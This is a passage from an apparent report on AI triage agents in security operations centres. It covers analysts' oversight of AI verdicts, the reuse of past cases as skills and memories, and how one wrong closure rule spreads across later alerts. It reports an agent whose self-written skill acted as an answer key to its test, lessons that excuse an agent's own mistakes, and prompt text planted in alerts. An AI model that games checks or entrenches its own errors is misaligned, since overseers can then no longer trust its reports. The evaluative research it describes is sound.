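The first reviewer may also remove uncertainty that the agent reports. On 26 of the 108 university tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's caveats before filing the report. They may have resolved the uncertainty, often with local knowledge, but anyone who reads the ticket later sees only the firm conclusion. A separate field for searches that failed or never ran would keep that information even if the analyst rewrites the text.

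### Planting known cases

A SOC can also measure its reviewers by slipping in cases whose answers it already knows. Bono did this in a trial to measure how security analysts behaved, but did not test whether planting cases regularly makes them more careful.

A SOC can test the agent by placing a known attack in the queue before the agent sees it, or test the reviewer by inserting a known attack already falsely labelled "harmless". The reviewer test works only if reviewers see some harmless verdicts. A SOC that reviews only malicious verdicts can still plant harmless emails labelled malicious, but this shows only how often reviewers accept a wrong "malicious" verdict. In Bono's trial, only the wrong "harmless" verdicts clearly made analysts less accurate.

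A useful estimate needs more than a few planted cases. If reviewers' true miss rate is 46%, a test with 50 cases would typically come within about 14 percentage points of it. The cases also need to resemble the SOC's real alerts, or analysts will learn to spot the tests. The SOC has to record which cases are planted so that nobody disables a real account because of one.

Repeating the test over several months would show whether reviewers become less careful over time. Bono's analysts spent less than an hour with the agent on average, which is too short to tell. A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* expected the trouble to come after the tool had worked well for a while: "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" If that happens, reviewers should miss a larger share of the planted attacks each month, even if the agent has not changed.

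## Turning finished cases into procedures for later ones

Once Dana has a working account again, the team has to decide what to keep from the case. With a good record, the next agent could go straight to the newly added phone. But anything shorter than the full record omits details that the next agent may need.

### What a SOC can keep from Dana's case

| What the SOC keeps | What it would contain | What it leaves out |
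|---|---|---|
| Raw record | The alert, every search with its results, the analyst's notes and the actions taken | Anything nobody searched for or wrote down, such as a phone call with Dana |
| Verdict and reason | "Real attack: stolen password, login approved on the attacker's phone" | The searches, and the evidence that ruled out a holiday |
| Written lesson | "When a phone approves an unusual login, check when that phone joined the account" | The facts of this case, and how often the check reveals an attack |
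| Query | A search for foreign logins approved by a phone added within the past hour | The reason for the search and for the one-hour limit |
| Full procedure | Steps for any unusual login: check the phone, search for the address on all accounts, call the employee, end the sessions | Whatever made this case different from others of its type |

People usually write the shorter forms from the longer ones, so the losses add up. For instance, the one-hour limit in the query comes from a single case in which the phone had been added eleven minutes earlier. An attacker who adds a phone in the morning and waits until evening would get past it. An analyst who finds the query a year later cannot tell whether the limit was a policy or a guess.

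Keeping the whole record avoids most of these losses, but an agent that reads all of it may be misled. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses failures in large computing infrastructure, which is a different job from investigating attacks. Its developers found that a full past report can bias the agent toward the previous cause. They therefore reduce each reviewed incident to a short signature. For Dana's case it might read:

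- **Scope:** three payroll accounts
- **Symptoms:** a foreign login with the right password and an approval by phone
- **Relevant change:** a phone added eleven minutes earlier
- **Mechanism:** the attacker approved the login on that phone
- **Distinguishing evidence:** the age of the phone, and the same network address on other accounts
- **Mitigation:** end the sessions, remove the phone and change the passwords

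In a new case, the signature suggests what to check, but evidence from the new case still has to confirm the cause.

A full procedure for an agent is often a skill, a file of instructions that the agent loads when a task needs it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such skills, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, the steps, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which the agent calls it. The survey distinguishes skills from memories, which record what happened rather than what to do. Dana's case supplies the steps, but a single case gives little evidence of how widely they apply or when an agent has searched enough.

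### Reusing analysts' closure reasons

A second system at Elastic reuses verdicts and reasons. At first its agents saw only the current alert and the related logs, and their verdicts were right about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the AI's summaries, because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand. The team kept the same model but gave the agents more to read:

- the investigation guide for the detection rule, in which the engineers who wrote the rule explain how to triage its alerts
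- details about the employee, such as whether he or she joined in the past 90 days or is about to leave
- the cases from the past 30 days that analysts closed for the same rule, with the closure reason, the analyst's notes and the AI's verdict at the time

Three agents then work in sequence. The first compares the new alert with the past cases. It has no tools, so text that an attacker plants in an alert cannot make it run anything, but could still influence its conclusions. The second follows the rule's guide, runs its own searches and reaches a verdict. The third writes the summary that analysts see.

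Past cases are useful because they contain local facts that detection rules lack. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, 48 of them false alarms. If Dana's alert came from such a rule, that history could also teach the agent the shortcut of closing every foreign-login alert. The 30-day limit increases this risk for rare attacks. If the last intruder in a payroll account appeared in the spring, an agent working in December would see only logins from employees on holiday.

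Elastic reports that verdict correctness has risen from 60% to 92%. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the reason that an analyst chose when closing the case. The analyst can see the AI's verdict before choosing, and can accept it with a button in Slack labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the notes and closes the case. The 92% therefore measures agreement, and agreement can rise without the verdicts getting better. If analysts accept every right verdict and some of the wrong ones, then:

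*measured correctness = a + (1 − a) × w*

where *a* is the AI's true accuracy and *w* is the share of its wrong verdicts that analysts accept. Several levels of true accuracy could produce a measured 92%:

| Wrong verdicts that analysts accept | True accuracy behind a measured 92% |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 46%, the rate for wrong "harmless" verdicts in Bono's phishing trial | 85% |
| 80% | 60% |

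In the last row, the AI has not improved at all. That is an extreme case, since the extra information very probably did help. But some of the rise could come just from analysts now reading the verdict first. When the figure was 60%, they were ignoring the summaries and mostly judging for themselves.

Accuracy figures like the 92% are also a poor measure of missed attacks, because always answering "false alarm" would score 96% on the rule with 48 false alarms out of 50. Elastic publishes no separate figure for attacks and does not say how many cases the 92% covers. It also added the guide, the employee details and the past cases at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown.

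The measure still helps the team find rules on which the AI and the analysts keep disagreeing, and tune the agents' instructions. To estimate accuracy, the SOC would need analysts to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's verdict.

Feedback from past cases probably corrects false alarms better than missed attacks. In both of Elastic's examples of this feedback, the AI had been too quick to call something suspicious. The agents can learn that they missed an attack only if an analyst notices it, which is less likely once the AI has called the case harmless.

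### A response team's routine as a skill

Alibaba's researchers tested a full procedure on the SecRespond servers, where agents had mostly followed alerts and missed backdoors that raised none. Wang and colleagues wrote skills based on the experience of a security response team whose product handles real customer cases. The skills describe how experts search a server and organise repairs, and include report templates. They contain no answers from the test, such as the locations of malicious files.

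Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence (the attacker's means of returning after a cleanup) rose from 68% to 88%, and its score for planning the removal rose from 49% to 75%. The largest gains were in repair plans by models that had previously planned badly. On the server with the hidden *.bashrc* commands, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's rose by 52 percentage points.

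Some of the planning gain may come from the templates, since a template with a space for "confirm that the service still works" prompts the model to include a step it would otherwise omit. This helps a SOC, but it does not mean the model has become better at working out what a repair needs. The same project produced the skills and the scoring checklist, so both may reflect the same assumptions about what a complete response includes.

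Some results got worse with the skill. GLM-5.1's detection score dropped by 12 points on a server running a Java web application and by 11 on one whose attacker had escaped from a container. Wang and colleagues think that these attacks left traces outside the categories listed in the skill, and that the model stopped searching when it reached the end of the list. On the Java server, for example, the attacker had hidden a backdoor in the database's plugin folder, where an agent working through a list of scheduled tasks, services and login files would have no reason to look.

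The explanation is plausible but untested. It fits the Java server better than the container server, where the attack is described elsewhere in the paper as one of the simpler ones, with a single way in and a linear sequence of steps. GLM-5.1 had also done unusually well on both servers without the skill, with the best detection score of all 23 models on the Java server and the second best on the container server. If scores vary from run to run, a second attempt would probably have scored lower even without the skill. One test would be to add the missing categories to the list and check whether the score recovers.

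Human analysts can have the same problem. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of a SOC, warns that strict playbooks can get analysts into a routine that discourages reasoning. A procedure could try to avoid this by ending with an open question, such as what else changed on the server around the time of the attack. Wang and colleagues did not try this. They conclude that agents need to learn from the outcomes of their own investigations.

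### Procedures written by experts and by agents

Experts have little time to write procedures, so a SOC may want its agents to write them. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from outside security. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks, seven of them in cybersecurity and the rest in fields such as science, finance and office work. A program checks whether each task has been solved. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the cybersecurity tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%.

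For three of the combinations, the researchers also had an agent write the skill. One session read the task and wrote a skill without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with that skill:

| Agent | No skill | Agent-written skill | Expert-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

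The agents did better with no skill than with one they had written. (The survey by Jiang and colleagues gives a loss of only 1.3 points, but that comes from an earlier version of the benchmark.)

Bad advice in the skills was only part of the reason. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skill, so its content could not have affected the result. In some Claude runs, writing the skill used up the effort meant for the task.

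When agents did use the skills, a wrong assumption in one could cause large errors. One skill stated as a "critical gotcha" that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and supplied a script that converted the units. Both later runs used the script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert-written skill warned against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes the example less clear-cut.

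One of the agents' few successes was misleading too. An agent had written its skill inside the test environment, and the skill worked as an answer key because it listed that program's faulty parts and the items the checker would inspect. A SOC could make the same mistake by turning Dana's case into a procedure that looks for one attacker's network address.

These skills also differ from lessons in a SOC because the agents wrote them before anyone had solved the task, whereas an agent writing after Dana's case would know how it turned out. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the SOC case. Its agent studies failed attempts, revises the skill, runs it again and submits each revision to a separate reviewer. With GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the benchmark's tasks, the resulting skills reached a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for expert-written skills and 45.5% with no skills.

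The result was reversed on the seven cybersecurity tasks, where the refined skills scored 51.4%, the same as no skill, and the experts' skills scored 68.6%. The gap is six attempts out of 35, too few to show that security is different. But Tao and colleagues say that their method needs a reliable automatic checker, and a SOC rarely has one. The nearest equivalent is the analyst's recorded reason for closing a case, which may repeat the AI's mistake.

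*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of systems that build up skills over time, finds that systems with a strong check before storing a skill usually do better than those that store whatever the agent proposes, so the check may matter more than who wrote the skill. But *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), which tested skills on investment tasks, found an advantage for human authors. In a follow-up experiment with four models, skills that agents wrote without testing raised scores slightly, by 0.039, and comparable human-written skills scored 0.066 higher than the agent-written ones.

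In Li and colleagues' tests, even expert-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. One of the two largest drops, 7.4 percentage points, was on a task with Suricata, a tool that detects network intrusions. On another intrusion-detection task, skills raised the pass rate from zero to 81.5%. The harmful skills typically prescribed one correct but demanding method, with no guidance on when to use it or what to do if it failed. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained an average of 0.7 points, while those with short or medium ones gained about 20.

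### What gets lost when a model tidies a procedure

Procedures need updating, and the easy way is to ask a model to improve the text, but untested rewrites can make them less effective. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on expert-written skills in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*. Six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, each rewrote the skills 30 times. They were told to find problems and improve the text, but they had no way to test the result. Each model then used its own versions on the SkillsBench tasks. The average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite and about 15 points lower after 30.

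To find out what the skills had lost, the researchers asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They then split the expert's skill into items and counted how many of the ten contained each one. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten were still there, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none, which the expert had supplied and the models had not. Restoring the missing expert-only items recovered most of the lost pass rate, about twice as much as restoring the other missing items.

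None of these skills came from a SOC, but SOC procedures are full of such items. "Check for signs of stolen credentials" would probably survive many rewrites. A model would not by itself write a sentence like "The travel office keeps the bookings, and payroll staff never change phones in the last week of the month," but that sentence could settle Dana's case in a minute.

Guo and colleagues also used this measurement to improve the skill. They left the expert's text unchanged, marked every item the model had not produced itself, and told the agent to include the marked items in its plan. This raised the pass rate by 4.8 points over the original skill.

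### Having people approve the changes

An agent can also suggest an edit to a runbook, the software engineer's version of a playbook, and leave the decision to a person. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) describe a 17-week trial of this at Amazon with eight engineers who kept a data reporting service running. The trial covered 232 tickets about software faults and customer problems, not attacks.

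For the first eight weeks, the agent only read the runbook and commented on new tickets. In the remaining nine, it also compared its first answer on each resolved ticket with what the engineers had done. It treated the difference as a gap in the runbook and suggested an edit. An engineer decided whether to turn the suggestion into a change, which a colleague then reviewed like a code change.

The review caught at least one bad suggestion from the agent, a step to check a log file that did not exist for that service. The agent had generalised from another service's runbook. A reader could easily approve such an edit because it looks sensible, and the next responder or agent would then waste time looking for the file or treat its absence as evidence. Procedures deserve more careful review than single verdicts because a mistake in a procedure can affect every later case of that type.

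The benefits are harder to see. The paper's text reports 28 runbook changes over the whole study, but its weekly tables list 28 in the first phase and 21 in the second. By the tables' figures, the rate fell from 36 changes per 100 tickets before the agent began suggesting edits to 14 per 100 afterwards. The suggestions may not have caused the drop, since the engineers had twice as many tickets in the second phase and perhaps fewer gaps left to fill, but they clearly did not produce many updates.

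D'Antonio and Xie also credit the system with faster resolution. But in their tables, the average time to resolve an automatic alarm rose from 4.2 days in the first phase to 4.7 in the second, and they give no comparison with the period before the agent was introduced. They acknowledge that the measurements are not convincing by themselves, and point to the engineers' favourable opinion of the system.

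They also recommend keeping an agent from reading its own feedback directly, because an agent that reads its own wrong advice will "convince itself to suggest bad solutions". Elastic's agents read their earlier verdicts and summaries alongside the analyst's reason for closing the case. They are told that the analyst's reason "should be seen as the truth". This helps when the analyst corrected the AI, but if the analyst pressed the button and accepted a wrong verdict, the record contains that verdict twice, labelled once as the AI's opinion and once as the truth.

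## How one wrong procedure affects later cases

If the agent turns a wrong verdict on one alert into a rule, the error can hide an attack in every later case the rule matches, as well as in the original one. The later cases then make the rule look reliable.

### From one wrong closure to a rule

The following example is invented. Dana's company installs software updates on its servers early on Sunday mornings, using an administrator account called svc-patch.

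| Date | What happens | What the SOC has on file afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 1 March | An intruder who has stolen the password for svc-patch runs commands on the payroll server at 02:10. The agent finds the update window in the calendar and closes the alert. | One case closed as routine maintenance |
| 2 March | The agent writes a rule: close alerts about svc-patch between 01:00 and 05:00 on Sundays. | The rule and one supporting case |
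| 8 March to 19 April | Another 40 alerts match the rule. Real updates caused 37 of them and the intruder caused 3. The agent closes all 40. | The rule and 41 supporting cases |
| 20 April | An analyst decides that the rule is too broad and deletes it. | 41 closed cases |
| 4 May | The agent summarises recent cases and writes a new rule: overnight activity by svc-patch is routine maintenance. | A new rule and 41 supporting cases |

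Forty-one closures without an exception provide almost no evidence that the alerts were harmless, because once the rule existed, the agent would have closed a matching alert whether or not it came from an attack. By Bayes' rule, a closure that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change the odds of an attack.

Even if someone had independently investigated 40 matching alerts and found no attack, the SOC could have concluded with 95% confidence only that attacks made up less than about 7% of such alerts. Lowering that limit below 1% would take about 300 checked cases with no attacks.

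*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls a stored lesson a "self-confirmation trap" when it recommends or excuses the agent's own mistake. In its example, an agent tries to pay for a changed booking with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. The payment fails, and the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, so it stores advice to reorder them and try again. That agent saw its payment fail, but nothing went visibly wrong when the other agent closed the svc-patch alert.

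### Four ways the error can spread

- *Direct reuse.* A new alert matches the rule, and the agent follows it. The rule was wrong from the start, and it hides the intruder again on each return visit.
- *Use outside the conditions where the rule held.* A rule can be right when the agent writes it. Suppose nobody had stolen the password and the Sunday rule was sound. If the company then moves its updates to Thursdays, the rule closes alerts at an hour when nobody should be using the account. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, warn that an agent may replay a skill drawn from one success in a situation it no longer fits.
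- *Imitation of similar past cases.* This needs no rule at all. Many systems, including Elastic's, give the agent past cases that resemble the new one. If the agent reads three svc-patch cases that ended as "routine maintenance", it may give the fourth the same verdict.
- *Error reproduction.* Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use this term for an error that returns in a newly written rule. The old rule shaped how the agent handled certain cases, and the agent later draws the same wrong conclusion from those cases. This is what happens on 4 May.

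Deleting the rule on 20 April stops the agent from applying it, whether correctly or incorrectly. The agent can still imitate the 41 cases and reproduce errors from them, because deleting the rule doesn't remove those cases.

### Lessons that were wrong or did not apply

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents fail because they follow something in memory. They ran deepseek-v4-flash on household tasks, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, everyday apps and retail customer service, either without memory or with one of five kinds of memory built from earlier runs.

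To find failures that memory might have caused, they picked out tasks that the agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. This gave 355 failures. A language model then compared each failed run with a run of the same task without memory, found where the two first differed, and assigned a cause:

| Cause of the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 |
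| It used a valid lesson where the lesson did not apply | 41 |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| It followed one lesson when memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

The first four rows add up to 184 failures, or 52% of the failures. That share depends on a language model's reading of the agent's reasoning. Agents' results also vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before, so memory probably did not cause many of the 171 failures.

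Different kinds of memory led to different kinds of mistakes. ExpeL, which keeps a running list of rules, produced 101 of the failures, and 31 of those came from wrong rules. AWM, which writes workflows only from successful runs, produced 68. Only 2 of those came from wrong lessons, but in another 24 the agent used a valid workflow in the wrong place or in the wrong way. Learning only from successes may prevent many wrong lessons, but it would not have prevented the svc-patch rule, because the SOC counted that closure as a success.

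Lee and colleagues trace wrong lessons to a lack of information. Each past run is labeled only as a success or failure, so whoever writes the lesson has to guess which of the agent's many actions mattered. According to one ExpeL rule, a household task with a lamp was finished once the object sat beside the lit lamp. The run behind the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule and failed a task it could solve without memory.

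In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues gave an agent deliberately wrong procedures. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. It solved 23% with no written procedure, 40% with a useful one and 20% with a version that contained an incorrect rule. The gap between 23% and 20% is about one task, so the experiment does not show that having a wrong procedure is worse than having none. However, the agent clearly lost the help that a correct procedure would have given.

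A wrong rule for closing alerts could be worse than a wrong skill of this kind. An agent that follows bad instructions in an app often gets an error and can try something else, but closing an alert produces no error and ends the agent's work on the case.

### Copying past cases

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the term *experience-following* for agents' tendency to copy what is in their memory. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. This helps when the stored output is right, but it also spreads errors from stored outputs to new tasks.

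They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, an older model. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and then followed one of four policies for adding its own results:

| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
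| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

(The driving figures are the share of planned paths close enough to the correct one. The others are the share of right answers.)

On the driving task, an agent that stored everything did worse than one that stored nothing new. Xiong and colleagues then repeated the test, retrieving the same cases but replacing the agent's own path in each with the correct one. The agent immediately did better, and its lead over the version with uncorrected memories grew as more cases accumulated. This is good evidence that stored mistakes were causing later ones.

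The network agent is the closest of the three to security work, but its results are much weaker. It read measurements of network traffic, such as packet rate and protocol, and chose one of 34 labels, including one for harmless traffic. Storing all 1,200 results, about 480 of them wrong, left its accuracy almost unchanged. Storing only the correct ones raised accuracy by about three percentage points, which could be chance. The score also counts missing an attack the same as confusing two kinds of attack.

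Deleting examples from the network agent's memory had a larger effect. When Xiong and colleagues had a language model judge which examples had led to poor results and deleted those, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. When they judged the examples by the known answers instead, deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. A SOC seldom has known answers, so deleting cases based on its agent's own judgments could remove those that contradict a wrong rule.

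An agent can also pick up a pattern that runs through many stored cases. In May 2026, *The Trap of Trajectory* tested this with three models and four memory systems on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. When a household task involves heating food, the agent tends to retrieve memories that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is usually right. It may then go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one, even if the task doesn't call for it.

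Memory made the agents better at ordinary tasks and more prone to this mistake. On the household tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy was 51.9% without memory and between 63.7% and 86.2% with it, depending on the memory system. The test also included cases designed to trigger a misleading pattern when the real cause was missing from memory. The model relied on the pattern in 7.3% of these cases without memory and in 61.8% to 77.4% with it. Some increase was inevitable, since an agent without memory has no stored pattern to follow. Such cases would also be less common in ordinary work.

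The svc-patch cases could mislead the agent in the same way. Most of the Sunday alerts are harmless because of the update schedule. If the case records leave out the schedule, the agent finds only an account name and a time of day that go with harmless verdicts, so it has no reason to judge these alerts differently when the schedule changes.

The harm may take a while to appear. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent's performance improved at first as its memory grew, then declined until it fell below that of an agent with no memory. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent accumulating memories behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. A SOC therefore can't conclude from a few good months that its stored cases are sound.

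### When a deleted rule comes back

Wang and colleagues looked for reproduced errors in agents that stored rules over ten rounds of household, shopping and science tasks. For each new rule, they traced which older rules the agent had read while producing the cases the new rule was based on. They flagged a rule as suspect if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks.

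In most of the six set-ups examined, a new rule was more likely to be suspect if at least one of the older rules it was based on was suspect. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks.

The finding is consistent with error reproduction but does not prove it. An old and a new rule may both look bad because the agent uses both on hard tasks. Wang and colleagues also do not report how many rules were in each group, so a large difference could come from a handful of rules. Their audit only compared rules after the runs were over. A direct test would plant a wrong rule, let the agent work with it, then delete the rule and see whether it returned.

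They also break the process into three steps, which is useful for estimating the risk:

*chance that the error returns = q × α × η*

Here *q* is the chance that the agent writes a new rule from cases that the old rule shaped, *α* is the chance that such a rule repeats the error, and *η* is the chance that the SOC then stores that rule. With invented values of 60%, 30% and 50%, the error has a 9% chance of returning each time the agent reviews its cases. If the agent does this every week, and the weeks are independent, the chance that the error returns within 12 weeks is about 68%. The small weekly risk adds up while the old cases stay in use.

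Agents can also strengthen a false belief without writing any rules. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, had models answer questions about simple facts from a store of records and add each answer to the same store, with nothing deleted. In 220 runs that began with 90% of the records false, 173 stores ended up mostly false, 39 mostly true and 8 in between. Two SOCs with the same agent and similar early mistakes could therefore end up with very different memories, and an average over many runs would not accurately describe either one.

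A model was more likely to repeat a false record about a fact it had learned less well. When all the records it retrieved were false, it copied them 71% of the time for the facts it had learned least well and 41% of the time for those it had learned best. This is a problem for local facts, such as when a company updates its servers, which no model learns in general training.

Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that accepted a new record only if it agreed with the records already in the store. The filter preserved the false majority and left the stores about 99% false. In the svc-patch example, a filter like this would accept the 41 closures and reject the first correct verdict. Adding true records early helped more than adding the same number late.

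### How much of this applies to a SOC

Most of this evidence comes from household chores, shopping, simple facts and similar tasks, so applying it to security investigations is an inference. No published study appears to have planted a wrong rule in a working SOC and followed it through later cases. Tsegai and colleagues, for example, start each investigation in their benchmark from a single alert, so their results do not show how an error spreads between cases.

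The network agent tested by Xiong and colleagues sorted security measurements into categories but did not investigate anything. *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (Luthra, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the email protection company Sublime Security, is closer to SOC work. The researchers gave small models up to 20 corrections from a stronger model on tasks such as sorting emails into phishing, spam and harmless. The small models stored the corrections as past errors, solved examples or short lessons. In some runs, the researchers deliberately supplied wrong corrections to check that accuracy fell, but they do not report by how much.

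The problem may well be worse in a SOC than in these tests. The household and shopping agents usually found out whether they had succeeded, and their memories included that result. A SOC has only the verdict, which may itself be wrong. An intruder can also exploit a wrong rule. Someone who uses svc-patch at 02:00 on a Sunday without being stopped has good reason to come back at the same time the next week.

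On the other hand, a SOC agent can search the logs again instead of relying on memory, and analysts review some of its work. Many of the tests also used small or old models. A stronger model might notice that the svc-patch commands came from an unfamiliar computer, unless the rule led it to close the alert before looking.

Ding and colleagues found that research on agent memory focuses on storing and retrieving information, and much less on correcting it or undoing its effects.

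### Five alerts from one intrusion

Suppose an intrusion causes five alerts and the agent misses each one 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of missing all five is:

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one intrusion in 100,000*

If one wrong rule covers all five alerts, the agent misses them together every time. The rule need not apply to many intrusions to undo most of the protection. In the table, the agent misses every alert in the intrusions that the rule covers, and still misses 10% of alerts independently in the rest:

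| Intrusions that the wrong rule covers | Attack alerts missed | Intrusions missed completely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.1% | 1 in 990 |
| 1 in 100 | 10.9% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 19.0% | 1 in 10 |

In the third row, the missed-attack rate rises by less than one percentage point, which a SOC would hardly notice, but the number of intrusions the SOC misses completely rises a thousandfold. A per-alert missed-attack rate can therefore hide a shared error.

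A rule that covers only some of an intrusion's alerts still makes the SOC more likely to miss it. If the rule covers three of the five alerts, the SOC depends on the other two, and the agent misses both in one intrusion in 100. Canale's pipeline missed few attacks partly because when Gemini 4 wrongly closed one alert, another from the same attack usually stayed open. A rule that matched every alert from an attack would remove that protection.

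Mistakes are rarely independent even without a shared rule, because the same model tends to misread the same evidence. If the five GPT-4.1 designs tested by Tsegai and colleagues had made unrelated mistakes, all five would have missed about 9 of the same attack alerts, but they missed 26. The one-in-100,000 figure is therefore the best case, and the starting odds in a real SOC are worse.

### What shared procedures do well

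By the same arithmetic, a shared procedure can also help a SOC. Suppose ten analysts share the svc-patch alerts equally, and only one of them knows to check which computer the commands came from. If the intruder sets off four alerts, the chance that at least one goes to that analyst is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the shared procedure includes the check, analysts will run it on all four alerts, and the SOC will find the intruder if the check works.

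Sharing a procedure replaces many people's separate habits, good and bad, with one method, so it leads to more mistakes only if that method is worse than the average habit. When the method is wrong, it repeats the same mistake across cases, which makes the mistakes more dangerous but also easier to correct. Someone who discovers one wrong svc-patch closure can fix the rule once and knows which other cases to reopen, whereas ten analysts who made unrelated mistakes would each need correcting separately.

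Practitioners value shared knowledge for similar reasons. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, one interviewee praised a knowledge base that junior analysts search with a language model, since nobody can look through 10,000 pieces of information by hand. Another SOC uses a similar system to train new staff at an office with high turnover.

On average, sharing also helped in the experiments on memory. In Lee and colleagues' tests, three existing memory methods raised the agent's average score from 79.5 to between 80.3 and 81.7, even though each caused some new failures. A fourth method, which gave the agent short lessons with a note of when each applied, raised it to 87.0. Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded on 49.0% of tasks with stored rules and about 41% without memory.

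However, averages can hide large differences between models. With ExpeL's rules, Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate on the household tasks in that study rose from 70.4% to 88.0%, while Llama-4-Scout's fell from 29.3% to 7.2%. A SOC that changes its model therefore can't assume that its old procedures will still help.

The reason one warning was false can also apply to warnings in other projects. In *Memoir*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a memory of reasons why past warnings from code-scanning tools were false. One reason, that a web framework already makes dangerous input safe, explained more than 30% of the warnings about one type of flaw, across more than 15 projects. At the technology company Tencent, the memory cut false alarms by 80.0% for one scanner and 94.6% for another, without retraining.

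Such a memory could also lead a system to dismiss real flaws. In the main test of Guan and colleagues' system, Memoir, 97.66% of the warnings it dismissed were false. But 95.66% of all warnings in the dataset were false, so dismissing every one would have been right almost as often. The test set had about 130 warnings, of which perhaps five or six were real. These figures suggest that Memoir dismissed about three real flaws, or roughly half.

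How quickly a shared procedure improves also depends on which mistakes people notice. Luthra and colleagues report that customers correct Sublime's email agent only after an error causes an incident with serious or visible consequences, and almost never confirm that it was right. A rule that closes alerts on a quiet intruder may never prompt such a correction, and cases that appear to support it will keep accumulating.

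## Testing, tracing and withdrawing procedures

Nobody tested the svc-patch rule before the agent began closing alerts with it. A tester could have signed in as svc-patch from an unfamiliar computer at 02:10 on a Sunday and watched the agent close the resulting alert. Without that test, the SOC has to find the fault later among thousands of closed alerts and work out which cases it affected.

### Before the agent uses a procedure

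A procedure needs a written statement of when it applies. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, give every skill five fields: preconditions, operation, output, a test of the output, and known ways it can fail. A sound version of the svc-patch rule might read:

- **Preconditions:** the calendar shows an update for that night, and the commands came from the update server
- **Operation:** look up both facts, then close the alert
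- **Output:** a verdict with both records attached
- **Test:** software outside the model blocks the closure if either record is missing
- **Known failures:** an intruder controls the update server, or the calendar is out of date

The agent's rule contained only an account name and some hours. A rule with every field filled in can still be wrong, but a reviewer can see at once when a test is missing. Song and colleagues wrote software that finds such gaps, along with duplicate and failing skills, without calling a language model. On simulated household tasks, cleaning up the skill library this way raised success rates by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points for agents that retrieve skills.

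The next step is to replay the procedure on past alerts with known answers. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) did this with data from a large company's SOC. For each of four alert types, an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 read 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions and wrote a triage skill. The agent then triaged the same alerts with the skill, and a model revised the skill in response to the mistakes. The software accepted a skill only if the agent missed none of the attacks among the 100 alerts, and chose the most accurate skill that passed. If none had passed, people would have kept triaging that type of alert.

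The researchers then tried the accepted skills on 150 later alerts of each type, and ran the agent without a skill for comparison. An "attack alert" here is one that the analysts escalated. (The false-alarm figures are worked out from the published scores.)

| Alert type | Later attack alerts | Attack alerts closed, without and with the skill | False alarms closed, without and with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
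| Phishing | 66 | 2% and 0% | 11% and 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 23% and 19% | 68% and 76% |
| Stolen password data | 19 | 17% and 0% | 51% and 47% |
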